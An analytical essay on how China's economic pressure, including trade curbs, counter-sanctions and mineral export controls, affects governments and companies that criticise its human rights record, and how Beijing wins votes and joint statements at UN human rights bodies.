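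In 2002–08, a country's exports to China fell by an estimated 16.9 per cent after its head of state or government met the Dalai Lama (*β* = −0.185; 1 − *e*^−0.185 = 0.169). A second statistical method gave a fall of 8.1 per cent from the same data, so the size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of about two. Exports had recovered by the second year after the meeting. Meetings with lower-ranking officials had no measurable effect, nor did visits in which no official received the Dalai Lama.

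Governments with a lot of trade to lose may avoid meeting the Dalai Lama, which would distort the comparison. Fuchs and Klann therefore used the Dalai Lama's travel dates, the length of his stays and the number of Tibet support groups in each country to predict meetings independently of trade. The estimated trade loss became slightly larger, and they found no sign in a further test that the simpler estimate was biased.

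It is less clear who cut the trade. Tariffs did not explain the fall. The only category that shrank consistently was machinery and transport equipment. Governments often help to sell these goods during state visits, which suggests that officials were responsible. But an analyst quoted in The Diplomat's *The Dalai Lama Effect* (2010) thought Chinese companies might have been cutting links on their own initiative. Fuchs and Klann also found no reliable effect before 2002. China had joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001 and Hu Jintao became party leader in 2002, so their data cannot separate the effect of a more assertive leadership from that of China's larger role in world trade.

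### Norway after the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize

Beijing punished Norway's government after the Nobel committee gave Liu Xiaobo the Peace Prize in October 2010, even though parliament appoints the committee and the government does not control its decisions. China froze high-level meetings and talks on a free trade agreement. Importers of Norwegian salmon faced slow veterinary checks and could not get licences for large quantities. Open sanctions would have broken World Trade Organization rules, but Beijing could present border checks as a food safety measure.

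Within days of the prize, Norway's fishing industry was worried about its salmon sales and shipowners about delayed approvals, NewsInEnglish.no reported. Yet the same site's *China trade rises despite boycott* later reported that Norway's exports to China grew by more than 50 per cent between 2010 and 2014. Some researchers concluded that the punishment had been mostly symbolic.

Kolstad (2016), in *Too big to fault?*, objected that these exports had been growing by almost 20 per cent a year before the prize, so they could rise and still fall short of what Norway would otherwise have sold. He estimated the shortfall by comparing Norway with a "synthetic Norway", a weighted average of other countries that resembled it before 2010. For fish, Iceland made up about 40 per cent of the average, the United States 35 per cent, and Chile and Canada the rest. Norway's direct fish exports to China were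 almost 6 per cent lower than the synthetic Norway's in 2011, 22 per cent lower in 2012 and 10 per cent lower in 2013. Its total exports to China were 3, 22 and 16 per cent lower in the same years. By 2014 both had more or less recovered.

If Icelandic exporters took over Norway's lost sales, however, the comparison would exaggerate the damage. Suppose Norway lost *x* and Iceland, with weight *w* in the mixture, gained all of it. The measured gap would be *x* + *wx*, so the true loss would be the gap divided by 1 + *w*. For fish, the gap was $176 million and Iceland's weight was 0.4, so the true loss would be about $125 million. Kolstad's range for all goods, worked out in the same way, is $780 million to $1.3 billion. Even the higher figure is less than 0.1 per cent of Norway's GDP over those three years.

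The estimates for single years are less certain. Kolstad repeated the analysis for countries that Beijing had not punished over the prize, to see how often a gap as large as Norway's appeared by chance. Norway stood out only in 2012, when its shortfall in fish exports was the second largest of 36, behind Japan, which had its own dispute with China.

Salmon was a good target for Beijing because fish made up almost 30 per cent of Norway's exports to China, while Norway supplied only about a tenth of China's fish imports. Kolstad found no sign that China imported less fish overall. *Market Integration through Smuggling* (Garcia and Nguyen, 2020) found statistical evidence that Norwegian salmon was still entering China across the border from Vietnam. *Effects of Insulting a Nation*, a master's thesis at a Norwegian business school, put the value of rerouted salmon at up to $560 million. If that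 is roughly right, Norwegian exporters lost much less than the direct trade figures suggest.

Kolstad also argues that the pressure changed Norway's foreign policy. He compared its votes on human rights resolutions in the UN General Assembly with those of another synthetic Norway, in which Denmark had a weight of 82 per cent. In 2011 Norway's agreement with China was 6.5 percentage points higher than the synthetic Norway's. The difference came from one of that year's 19 resolutions, a text on racism that China and the developing countries had proposed. Norway voted for it, while EU members abstained because they thought it restricted free expression.

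That is weak evidence for Kolstad's conclusion that Norway traded concessions on human rights for access to the Chinese market. The extra agreement had disappeared by 2012, when exporters suffered most, and trade recovered only later. Norwegian ministers did try to placate Beijing in other ways. NewsInEnglish.no's *Støre makes new overture to China* reported that in 2011 the foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, praised China at length in Norway's main business newspaper but did not apologise for the prize. In 2014 the government declined to receive the Dalai Lama officially.

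By then fish exports had recovered, so lost sales cannot explain the snub. The diplomatic freeze is a more likely reason, since it lasted until December 2016, when Norway's foreign minister flew to Beijing and restored ties. In a joint statement, Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's "core interests", a phrase Beijing uses for matters such as Tibet and Taiwan.

### Small losses and large fears

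Other studies find that exporters usually recover quickly. Du, Ju and colleagues (2017), in *Bilateral trade and shocks in political relations*, argued that annual figures are misleading because most disputes with China last only weeks or months. Using monthly data for 1990–2013, they found that a typical worsening of relations slowed growth in exports to China for a month or two and then had no measurable effect. Their method averages the effects of ordinary disputes with a few large or neighbouring countries, so it does not rule out a longer penalty for what Beijing considers a serious affront. *Bilateral Trade and Shocks in Political Relations* (2018) also warned that the pattern might not hold after 2013, particularly if a government put its political position ahead of trade.

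The best-measured case since then began in 2020, when Australia called for an international inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Although the dispute was not about human rights, Beijing used a familiar method, restricting imports of Australian barley, wine, coal, lobster, cotton, copper and timber, among other goods. Australia's trade in these goods had been worth about A$25 billion in 2019, or 1.3 per cent of its GDP, according to the Council on Geostrategy's *The People’s Republic of China’s economic coercion in the Indo-Pacific* (2025). Exporters sold most of them elsewhere. The Australian government's Productivity Commission later estimated the damage at 0.009 per cent of GDP, according to Air Freight News' *China trade curbs had little effect on Australia GDP, study says*.

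That figure leaves out the cost of finding new customers. The Institute for International Trade's *Quantifying the impact of Chinese coercion on key Australian commodity exports* (2023) explains that the commission's model assumes all markets have fully adjusted. High world prices for some commodities also helped exporters. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Hidden Lessons from China’s Coercion Campaign against Australia* cites another study, which put the real losses between 2020 and 2022 at A$20 billion even after exporters had redirected their goods. The two estimates are far apart partly because only the second counts what companies lost while the economy was adjusting. The Lowy Institute's *It’s no surprise Australia shrugged off China’s campaign of trade coercion* says Beijing did not get the policy changes it wanted.

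Japanese seafood exporters adapted in a similar way. China's restrictions almost ended their direct sales to China, but *Does Economic Coercion Work?* (2026) found that sales to other markets then grew fastest for the products that had depended most on China. After the restrictions, a product's monthly sales to the rest of the world were about 17 per cent higher for every extra 10 percentage points of its exports that had previously gone to China.

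These losses are mostly smaller than earlier warnings suggested. If governments keep quiet because they expect worse, Beijing can silence them while imposing few penalties, and they never learn how small the damage would have been. The measured losses may still understate what some silent governments would face, because they come from countries that offended Beijing, and the countries with the most to lose may have avoided offending it. A loss that is small for a country can also ruin a lobster exporter, who has much more reason to lobby for silence than the average citizen has to object to it.

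Exaggerated fear is easier to reduce than real dependence. Governments can publish the losses and compensate the few companies that bear them. They can also act together, so that Beijing cannot easily punish one critic by buying from its competitor. Fuchs and Klann suggested that leaders receive the Dalai Lama jointly. In 2023 the EU adopted a regulation that lets it respond to pressure on any member with trade restrictions.

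### How one member can silence a bloc

One government can block a joint statement that needs every member's approval. At the Human Rights Council in June 2017, the EU planned to criticise China's treatment of activists and dissidents in its usual statement on countries of concern. All 28 members had to approve the text, but Greece refused, so the EU made no statement. Business Recorder's *Greece blocks EU statement on China human rights at UN* (2017) reported that a Greek official called it "unconstructive criticism of China". Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch said this was the first time the EU had failed to make its statement at the Council.

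The year before, the Chinese state shipping company COSCO had bought 51 per cent of Piraeus, Greece's largest port. FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, blamed the veto on Greece's commercial ties in *Blocking of EU Human rights diplomacy in favour of authoritarian countries* (2017). China's foreign ministry praised the "correct position" of "the relevant EU country", according to Reuters (2017). This does not prove that Beijing asked for the veto, since a government that hopes for more investment may offer such a favour unprompted. FIDH also objected that Greece had shielded Egypt, another business partner, which suggests that Athens was not responding only to Chinese pressure.

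A unanimity rule makes such favours very valuable. If each of 28 governments has an independent 2 per cent chance of objecting to a statement, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.98²⁸, or about 57 per cent. The statement therefore fails more than four times in ten, even though each member is almost certain to agree. Under majority voting, Beijing would need to win over about half the members to block the statement, rather than just one.

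Greece's objection kept the EU from speaking for one session. At the Council's next session, in September 2017, Estonia spoke for the EU, as Dui Hua recorded, and Germany also made its own statement. But other members have used the veto too. In March 2017 Hungary, which also received Chinese economic support, kept the EU's name off a joint letter about the reported torture of detained Chinese lawyers, according to the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy's *Greece blocks EU criticism of China on human rights at UN*. In 2021 Hungary blocked EU statements on Hong Kong.

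### The reply to the Xinjiang sanctions

On 22 March 2021 all the EU's members agreed to sanction four Chinese officials and a security body over abuses in Xinjiang. Beijing retaliated the same day with counter-sanctions, the penalties it imposes on foreign officials, researchers, organisations or companies in response to sanctions or criticism. It named ten people and four bodies, which it accused of harming China's sovereignty and spreading "lies and disinformation" (Parry, 2021, *Chinese counter-sanctions on EU targets*). The people included five members of the European Parliament, national politicians, and the researchers Adrian Zenz and Björn Jerdén. The bodies included the German research institute MERICS and the Parliament's human rights subcommittee. Beijing barred the ten people from entering China, Hong Kong and Macau and from doing business with China.

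Beijing lost a treaty it wanted because it sanctioned five members of the European Parliament. In December 2020, after seven years of talks, negotiators had agreed on an EU–China investment agreement, which needed the Parliament's approval to take effect. After the sanctions, the Parliament halted official dialogue with China, and in May 2021 it voted 599 to 30 not to consider the agreement while the sanctions lasted.

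In September 2024 China began trying to restore contact, according to the European Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs*, and at the end of April 2025 it lifted its sanctions on sitting members and the Parliament's committees. Bermingham, in *China lifts sanctions on EU lawmakers amid transatlantic strains caused by Trump*, called this the first firm concession in a campaign to draw Europe away from Washington. Europe did not have to drop its own Xinjiang sanctions in return. According to DW's *China lifts sanctions on MEPs in EU 'charm offensive'* (2025), the investment agreement was still unlikely to be revived.

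Beijing did not lift all the sanctions. Reinhard Bütikofer, who had since left the Parliament, remained under sanctions, and the Belgian politician Samuel Cogolati told The Brussels Times that he did too. The announcement did not cover the researchers. Beijing wanted something from the Parliament, which could hold up a treaty, but scholars who study Xinjiang have no such leverage.

Companies were easier to punish. In 2020 the Swedish clothing chain H&M expressed concern about reports of forced labour in Xinjiang and said its suppliers would no longer use cotton from there. On 24 March 2021, two days after the EU sanctions, the Communist Youth League attacked that statement on social media. The main Chinese shopping platforms soon removed H&M's products, and its shops disappeared from map apps. The company's sales in China fell by about a quarter that spring. H&M removed the statement from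 its website and said it wanted to win back its Chinese customers, but its shop on Tmall, one of the largest platforms, did not reopen until August 2022.

Many shoppers were probably angry without official prompting. But shoppers could not remove H&M from online maps. The platforms did that, and they had good reason to follow the Youth League's lead. The boycott did Beijing little economic harm because Chinese clothing brands could take over the lost sales, although H&M also employed Chinese staff and bought from Chinese factories. Other brands could see how much business H&M had lost over an old statement.

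### From boycotts to laws

On 10 June 2021 China's legislature passed the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which gave counter-sanctions a firm legal basis. The law covers anyone who helps draft, decide or carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or organisations. The government may refuse them visas, freeze their property in China and forbid people in China to deal with them. It may also punish their close relatives. Beijing has used the law against campaigners as well as officials. In July 2021 it sanctioned Sophie Richardson, then China director of Human Rights Watch, and in December 2024 it sanctioned two Canadian groups that campaign for Uyghurs and Tibetans.

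The law also forbids organisations and individuals from helping to carry out foreign sanctions, and it lets Chinese companies sue those who do. This clashes with the American import ban on goods from Xinjiang, because a clothing company that drops Xinjiang suppliers to satisfy US customs risks a penalty in China. In February 2025 China's commerce ministry put PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, on its "unreliable entity list" after investigating it for boycotting Xinjiang cotton. The ministry had created that list in 2020 under separate rules.

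In March 2025 the Chinese government issued detailed rules for applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The rules specify that the government can seize a target's intellectual property and shares as well as cash, and restrict its trade, investment and access to Chinese data. A revised Foreign Trade Law, in force since March 2026, widened the government's powers to cut off trade with foreigners it accuses of harming China's sovereignty or security. Such laws also give foreign companies a reason to avoid the conflict by buying less from China.

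### Critical minerals

When China stopped buying from Australian and Norwegian exporters, they could look for other customers. A factory that cannot get Chinese rare earths has far fewer options, because China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. These metals are used in the magnets of electric motors and many weapons. In 2010, Beijing cut off rare-earth exports to Japan after a collision near islands that both countries claim. It then tightened state control over its poorly regulated rare-earth industry, according to RSIS's *China's Use of Economic Punishment*.

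In April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. The Swedish National China Centre (2025) reported that the rules also delayed deliveries to Europe, where some factories stopped production. The centre, whose director, Jerdén, is one of the researchers China sanctioned in 2021, suggested that Beijing might have meant this as a warning to the EU not to side with Washington. Licensing would suit that purpose because officials can approve one company's shipment and delay another's without announcing a penalty.

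Beijing announced much broader controls in October 2025, covering some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. After a truce with Washington, it suspended them until 10 November 2026 but kept the April licensing rules. China is also exposed to similar pressure. When Western governments threatened in 2024 to cut off banks that dealt with sanctioned Russian companies, Chinese banks stopped transactions with Russian banks, according to the Takshashila Institution's *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (2026).

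China's best-known uses of mineral controls have been in disputes over trade, technology and territory, not human rights. But a government whose carmakers depend on Chinese export licences has to consider the risk to their supplies before it criticises Beijing about anything. The threat weakens over time because customers who have lost supplies once will pay for alternatives. After 2010 Japan helped to finance an Australian producer, and over the following decade China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90 to about 60 per cent.

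## How Beijing wins votes at UN human rights bodies

Beijing wants governments that worry about Chinese trade to support it at the United Nations, or at least stay silent. Western governments failed all eleven times they asked the Commission on Human Rights to adopt a resolution on China between 1990 and 2004, and failed again in 2022 when they asked the Human Rights Council to debate Xinjiang. In most years, a no-action motion kept the Commission from voting on China's conduct.

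Their one early success came from the Sub-Commission on Prevention of Discrimination and Protection of Minorities, a panel of experts who advised the Commission. In August 1989 it adopted a mildly worded resolution on China by 15 votes to 9. Government delegates on the Commission voted openly, but the Sub-Commission's members sat as individuals and voted by secret ballot, so Beijing could not tell whom to punish. The panel also passed a resolution on Tibet by secret ballot in 1991.

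### Eleven attempts at the Commission

The no-action motion suited governments that did not want to defend the Tiananmen killings. A delegate who voted for one could tell the Chinese that he had protected them, while telling everyone else that he had taken no position on the facts.

| Year | For taking no action | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 17 | 15 | No vote on the resolution |
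| 1992 | 27 | 15 | No vote on the resolution |
| 1993 | 22 | 17 | No vote on the resolution |
| 1994 | 20 | 16 | No vote on the resolution |
| 1995 | 22 | 22 | Motion failed; the resolution then lost, 20–21 |
| 1996 | 27 | 20 | No vote on the resolution |
| 1997 | 27 | 17 | No vote on the resolution |
| 1999 | 22 | 17 | No vote on the resolution |
| 2000 | 22 | 18 | No vote on the resolution |
| 2001 | 23 | 17 | No vote on the resolution |
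| 2004 | 28 | 16 | No vote on the resolution |

No country proposed a resolution on China in 1991, when Washington wanted Beijing's cooperation over Iraq, or in 1998, 2002, 2003 or 2005. Between the first two votes, the UN enlarged the Commission from 43 members to 53 and gave all the new seats to Africa, Asia and Latin America. At the second vote, in 1992, the no-action motion gained ten votes while the opposition stayed at 15. Some existing seats had also changed hands, so the new seats do not explain the whole change, but they gave more votes to the regions where Beijing had most of its support.

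The critics came closest in March 1995. The no-action motion tied and so failed, and the Commission voted on a resolution about China for the first and only time. The resolution lost by 20 votes to 21, with 12 members abstaining. Russia voted against the no-action motion but then also voted against the resolution. If Russia had voted yes, the resolution would have passed by 21 to 20.

*Chinese Diplomacy, Western Hypocrisy and the U.N. Human Rights Commission* (1997), a Human Rights Watch report, describes Beijing's lobbying over the next two years. Chinese leaders visited Commission members in Africa and Latin America and offered trade and aid, and President Jiang Zemin toured six African countries in May 1996. That year's no-action motion passed by seven votes.

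Beijing also tried to divide the Europeans, who had until then sponsored the resolution as a bloc. Early in 1997 France announced that it would not take part, and Germany, Italy and Spain followed. Denmark presented the draft instead. China's foreign ministry warned the Danes that political and economic relations would suffer, and after the vote Beijing postponed official visits with Denmark and with countries that had backed it, including the Netherlands. When French President Jacques Chirac visited Beijing in May, China ordered 30 Airbus planes, worth about $1.5 billion. China needed aircraft anyway, so the order does not prove that the two governments had made a deal. But other European governments could see that Beijing had treated France better than Denmark, and in February 1998 the EU's foreign ministers agreed that no member would sponsor a resolution that year.

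The United States dropped its draft resolution in 1998, after Beijing freed Wei Jingsheng and promised to sign the covenant on civil and political rights. It tried again from 1999 to 2001 with little European help and never got more than 18 votes against a no-action motion. The effort had come to depend on the United States, which lost its seat on the Commission in 2001, and the following spring no other government was willing to sponsor a resolution.

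### The vote on Xinjiang

Critics of the Commission hoped the Human Rights Council would behave differently, but nobody tested this on China for 16 years. In 2022, after OHCHR's assessment of Xinjiang found possible crimes against humanity, a mostly Western group of states responded with a very modest draft. According to OpenGlobalRights' *The Human Rights Council’s failure to protect Uyghurs in China*, the draft had in effect two paragraphs, one taking note of the assessment and the other proposing a debate the following March.

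On 6 October the Council rejected the draft by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions, and some delegates applauded. Axios' *UN Human Rights Council rejects debate on Xinjiang abuses* reported that the Council had defeated a motion only once before.

| Regional group | Seats | For the debate | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
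| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 13 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Africa | 13 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 47 | 17 | 19 | 11 |

The two European groups hold only 13 of the 47 seats, so China's critics cannot win without support from other regions. Somalia was the only African country to vote for the debate. The only votes for it from Asia and the Pacific came from Japan, South Korea and the Marshall Islands, and the only ones from Latin America came from Honduras and Paraguay.

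The result was close enough for a handful of governments to have changed it. A motion passes if more members vote for it than against it, and abstentions do not count. Let *a* be the number of "no" voters who switch to "yes", *b* the number of abstainers who vote "yes", and *c* the number of "no" voters who merely abstain. The debate would have gone ahead if

17 + *a* + *b* > 19 − *a* − *c*,

which simplifies to 2*a* + *b* + *c* > 2. Two "no" votes turned to "yes" would have been enough, giving 19–17. So would three abstainers voting "yes" (20–19), or three opponents abstaining (17–16). Ukraine, which had abstained, said afterwards that it supported the debate. Human Rights Watch (2022) therefore put the real margin at 19 to 18, though the change came too late to affect the result.

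Beijing had lobbied hard. A Western diplomat quoted in DW's *UN Human Rights Council against opening debate on Xinjiang* (2022) called the choice "genuinely difficult" for countries with economic ties to China, and added that governments always hesitate to vote against a permanent member of the Security Council. The next day, the same 47 governments voted to appoint a special investigator for human rights in Russia, another permanent member, and in November they voted on Iran.

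| Date in 2022 | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Hold a debate on Xinjiang | 17 | 19 | 11 |
| 7 October | Appoint an investigator for Russia | 17 | 6 | 24 |
| 24 November | Investigate Iran's crackdown on protesters | 25 | 6 | 16 |

The proposal on Russia got as many "yes" votes as the proposal on China and was far more intrusive, yet it passed easily because only six members opposed it. At least 13 governments that voted against even discussing Xinjiang did not vote against the proposal on Russia. Russia had invaded Ukraine that February and was unusually isolated, so the comparison somewhat overstates China's influence. Even so, permanent membership of the Security Council cannot explain why China won, because Russia is a permanent member too.

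Few of the governments that voted with Beijing defended its policies on their merits. Human Rights Watch noted that none of them endorsed the claim that detainees were receiving vocational training or disputed OHCHR's finding about crimes against humanity. Indonesia's delegate said that his country could not close its eyes to the suffering of fellow Muslims, but he voted against holding the debate. Mexico and Argentina said they preferred dialogue, but they did not vote for the debate either.

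### Rival lists of signatures

Most criticism of China at the Council and the Third Committee has come in joint statements, which cannot be defeated because they are not put to a vote. Twelve governments made the first such statement at the Council in March 2016. From 2019, Beijing responded with counter-statements that had more signatories, usually read out by a friendly country such as Cuba or Pakistan.

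| Date | Where | Critics of China | Supporters claimed by China's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Council (letters) | 22 | 37 |
| October 2019 | Third Committee | 23 | 54 |
| October 2020 | Third Committee | 39 | 45 |
| October 2021 | Third Committee | 43 | 62 |
| October 2022 | Third Committee | 50 | 66 |
| October 2023 | Third Committee | 51 | 72 |
| October 2024 | Third Committee | 15 | 80 |

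Until 2023 both lists grew as governments that had stayed out of the argument took sides. The number of critics more than doubled in four years, despite threats. Human Rights Watch's *39 Countries at UN Express 'Grave Concerns' About China's Abuses* reported that, according to diplomats in 2020, China was warning delegations of economic and political consequences if they signed. Two years later China's mission wrote to other delegations demanding that they boycott a meeting with Uyghur campaigners at UN headquarters. Human Rights Watch's *Record Number of States Condemn China's Persecution of Uyghurs* reported that delegates filled the room anyway.

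Chinese pressure on a single country could still work. In June 2021 Ukraine signed a statement on Xinjiang at the Council and then withdrew its name. Diplomats told the Associated Press that China had threatened to withhold at least 500,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine.

The lists are also a poor guide to how governments vote. Human Rights Watch's *UN Member Countries Condemn China's Crimes Against Humanity* says that in past years Beijing counted countries that did not know they were on its list. Qatar withdrew from the supportive letter of July 2019, saying it wanted to stay neutral, but in 2022 it voted against holding the debate. South Korea voted for the debate but did not sign the critical statement a few weeks later.

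### Why the critics' list shrank

In October 2024, Australia read out a statement on Xinjiang and Tibet on behalf of 15 governments, down from the 51 that had signed a statement a year earlier. Fifteen governments also signed another statement in November 2025, but only five of them (Australia, Britain, Japan, Lithuania and the United States) had also joined the 2024 statement.

Several governments missing from the list of signatories in 2024 returned in 2025, which suggests that Beijing had not won them over. Palau and Paraguay, for example, signed in 2023 and 2025 but not in 2024. The 2024 and 2025 lists are both short, but together they name 25 governments. Some of the governments that dropped out in 2025, including France, Canada and the Netherlands, were still raising China's human rights record at the Council in September 2026.

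A change in how the organisers gathered signatures fits these facts better than a collapse in support. The Tibetan exile government's report on the 2024 statement (Central Tibetan Administration (2024)) lists Japan and 14 Western countries as signatories, all close partners. The list looks more like a drafting group than the result of an open invitation. The 2025 statement came from a different set of countries. In 2024, Australia had relied on OHCHR's findings and asked China to carry out its recommendations. The Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN's *Joint Statement on the Human Rights Situation in China* (2025) cites only "credible reports" and does not mention OHCHR. It also covers Christians, the Falun Gong spiritual movement and Hong Kong's bounties on activists abroad. Governments that mainly wanted China to answer to the UN's own human rights office had less reason to sign it.

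The shorter lists still helped Beijing, because a small country is safer from retaliation as one of 51 signatories than as one of 15. Leaders are safer receiving the Dalai Lama together for the same reason.

In 2026 China's critics mostly made separate statements. The International Service for Human Rights' *HRC63* (2026) reports that at the Council's September session France, Britain and Canada each called for action on the Xinjiang assessment, and that Albania, Montenegro and Liechtenstein joined an EU statement. Global Times' *China rebukes certain Western countries over human rights criticism* (2026) reports that Britain, Australia, Japan, Ireland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania all criticised China at the Third Committee's opening debate in October, and that China answered them in a single angry reply. A joint statement could still have come later in the year, since the previous year's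 was dated 21 November.

China's diplomats won broad support for a joint statement in autumn 2026 by keeping its text general. Their ambassador in Geneva delivered it on 30 September on behalf of 71 countries, up from 60 for a similar statement in March. Xinhua's *China calls for improving global human rights governance* (2026) reports that it called for fairness, sovereign equality and respect for the UN Charter. It did not ask anyone to defend the camps in Xinjiang. China's critics can also attract many states with general language. More than 90 backed a general pledge to defend the UN's human rights work in 2026, according to ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026).

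Fewer countries sign China's more confrontational statements. In October 2020 China spoke at the Third Committee for 26 countries that denounced Western sanctions and racism (The Manila Times, 2020). On 1 October 2026 it made another statement against sanctions for 28 countries, only two more than in 2020 (Xinhua, *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN*, 2026).

### The American withdrawals

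The United States has twice stopped participating in the Council. President Trump withdrew in June 2018, complaining of bias against Israel and abusive governments among the members. The United States returned under President Biden and held a seat from 2022 to 2024. In February 2025 Trump ordered an end to American participation, and that November the United States skipped the Council's scheduled review of the American human rights record.

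When the United States does not hold a seat, another country in the Western group does, so China's critics do not automatically lose a vote. Portugal or Iceland, for example, would very probably have voted as the United States did in October 2022. American diplomats matter more for the votes they can win from other countries. The United States has embassies and aid programmes in many of the countries that abstain, and the Commission's closest vote on China came in a year when the Americans and Europeans lobbied together.

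The first withdrawal also shows that other countries can organise without Washington. The United States did not sign the critical letter of July 2019, and Britain and Germany led the statements that raised the number of critics from 23 to 39. But the critics lost in 2022 with the Americans back on the Council, so the withdrawals cannot be the main reason for China's success. They have most clearly helped China accuse the United States of double standards, because American delegates end up telling China to accept scrutiny that their own government has just refused.

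### Why governments side with Beijing

Trade alone cannot explain the votes, though it is the explanation Western diplomats offer most often. Japan, South Korea and Germany all sold a great deal to China, and all voted for the Xinjiang debate. But they are rich countries allied with the United States, and poorer countries without such protection may well be more cautious.

Countries that recognise Taiwan can test this. Beijing claims the island as its own and has no diplomatic relations with governments that recognise it, so it has fewer visits, loans and projects to take away from them. If South Korea is counted as rich, four developing countries outside Europe voted for the debate in 2022: Honduras, the Marshall Islands, Paraguay and Somalia. All but Somalia recognised Taiwan at the time. The critics' list of 2020 included Haiti, Honduras, Palau and the Marshall Islands, which all recognised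 Taiwan. The signatories in 2023 included Eswatini, Guatemala, Nauru, Palau and Paraguay, which also recognised Taiwan, but Fiji and Liberia signed despite having relations with Beijing.

This pattern suggests that many poor countries stay silent because of what they get, or hope to get, from China. The evidence is not conclusive, because governments that recognise Taiwan may also sign to please Taipei or Washington, and there are too few of them to separate the two explanations.

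Researchers have tried to measure such influences with regression, which estimates how closely two factors are related while holding others constant. In *The Foreign Policy Consequences of Trade* (2013), Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps studied African and Latin American countries between 1992 and 2006. They found that the more a country traded with China, the more often it voted with China on General Assembly resolutions about human rights in particular countries. Georg Strüver's *What Friends Are Made Of* (2016) covered more countries and more factors, and found that governments agreed more closely with China if they repressed their citizens to a similar degree or received Chinese aid.

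Even the aid result is hard to interpret, because China may be rewarding governments that already vote with it instead of winning new votes. Axel Dreher and colleagues found in *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (2018) that Chinese aid to Africa went disproportionately to governments that voted with Beijing. If China is rewarding loyal governments, part of the link between aid and votes exists because votes attract aid, and a rival lender could not win those votes simply by offering more money.

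A more basic difficulty is that the UN has almost never voted on China, so these studies rely on votes about other countries, such as Iran or Myanmar. A government might vote with China on Myanmar for its own reasons and still resist Chinese pressure over Xinjiang. The joint statements are about China, but governments don't have to sign them or explain why they didn't, and some names on Beijing's lists are unreliable. The October 2022 vote avoids these problems, but it gives researchers only 47 cases, in which trade, loans, region and type of government are closely correlated.

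Democracies are less likely than other governments to defend China openly, but many are still unwilling to criticise it. In that vote, almost all the governments that supported the debate had come to power in competitive elections, with Somalia the clear exception. Those that voted against included China, Cuba, Eritrea, Qatar, Sudan, the United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan and Venezuela. But three democracies, Indonesia, Namibia and Nepal, also voted against, and India, Brazil, Mexico and Argentina abstained.

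Authoritarian governments have a reason beyond money to help China, because a Council that can examine Xinjiang can examine them next. China's ambassador, Chen Xu, made this argument to the members just before the vote: "today China is targeted. Tomorrow any other developing country could be targeted." It persuades governments like those that joined China's statement in October 2020, which included Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Most of these governments were already under Western sanctions or UN investigation, so Beijing had little need to pay them to sign a text against sanctions.

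### Muslim-majority states

Campaigners had hoped for more from governments that speak up for Muslims elsewhere. Seventeen members of the Council in 2022 belonged to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), which coordinates Muslim-majority and some other states at the UN. Only one of them, Somalia, voted to debate Xinjiang, while twelve voted against and four abstained. Support was higher among the other African, Asian and Latin American members, with five voting for the debate, seven against and five abstaining. Turkey also supported the proposal but had no seat on the Council.

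These governments do not oppose all scrutiny of individual countries. In July 2022 Pakistan introduced another Council resolution on Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and it has consistently supported investigations into the rights of Palestinians. That October it cited non-interference as a reason not to discuss the Uyghurs. Myanmar could do much less than China to reward or punish Pakistan.

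In *It's the politics, stupid* (2020), Barbara Kelemen and Richard Turcsányi concluded that politics explained Muslim countries' responses to the Xinjiang crackdown better than economic dependence did. Many of these governments distrust Islamist movements and restless minorities at home, and they can find China's counter-terrorism argument convenient or even convincing. Dependence probably matters more for Pakistan, which borrows heavily from China, than for Qatar or the Emirates, which are rich and have other customers for their oil and gas. Dolkun Isa, then president of the World Uyghur Congress, called the vote a disaster and said that the reaction of Muslim countries had disappointed him most.

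### Resentment of Western selectivity

When responding to accusations about Xinjiang, Chinese diplomats almost always make accusations about the West. In October 2026 Sun Lei, China's deputy ambassador to the UN, replied to his critics by bringing up poverty in Britain, Japan's treatment of the Ainu and the lasting harm of colonialism. He also accused them of ignoring injustice to the people of Palestine, Iran and Cuba.

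Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America share this resentment, with some reason. Western states have protected friendly governments from criticism, and the United States has refused scrutiny that it demands for others. OpenGlobalRights supported the Xinjiang debate but counted possible double standards among the valid concerns that the debate's sponsors had to address.

It is much harder to show that this resentment decides votes. A government that sincerely wanted equal treatment would have a reason to vote for both a debate on Xinjiang and inquiries into Western allies. Most of China's defenders supported only the inquiries. The complaint probably has more effect on governments already inclined to abstain, because it gives them a respectable explanation. Western consistency could sway them, for example if the sponsors of a text on China also supported inquiries into their own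 allies.

### The comparison with Iran

In November 2026 the Third Committee adopted a resolution on Iran's human rights record for the 24th year running, so a general objection to condemning countries by name does not explain why governments protect China. Canada led the drafting, and 46 countries sponsored the text. According to Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, 76 countries voted for it, 27 voted against and 64 abstained. China voted against, along with Russia, India, Indonesia and Pakistan. The United States and Israel abstained.

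Nobody has put a resolution on Xinjiang to the same committee. If every government that signed one of the rival 2023 statements had voted accordingly and the rest had abstained, such a resolution would have lost by 51 to 72. It would have received 25 fewer votes in favor than the resolution condemning Iran, and 45 more against.

At most 27 governments voted for Iran out of concern for the principle of non-interference. Even if all 27 were also on China's list, at least 45 of China's claimed supporters must have had some other reason. The comparison is imperfect, because the figures come from different years and signing a friendly statement commits a government to less than voting does. But these governments also have much more to gain, and more to fear, from Beijing than from Tehran.

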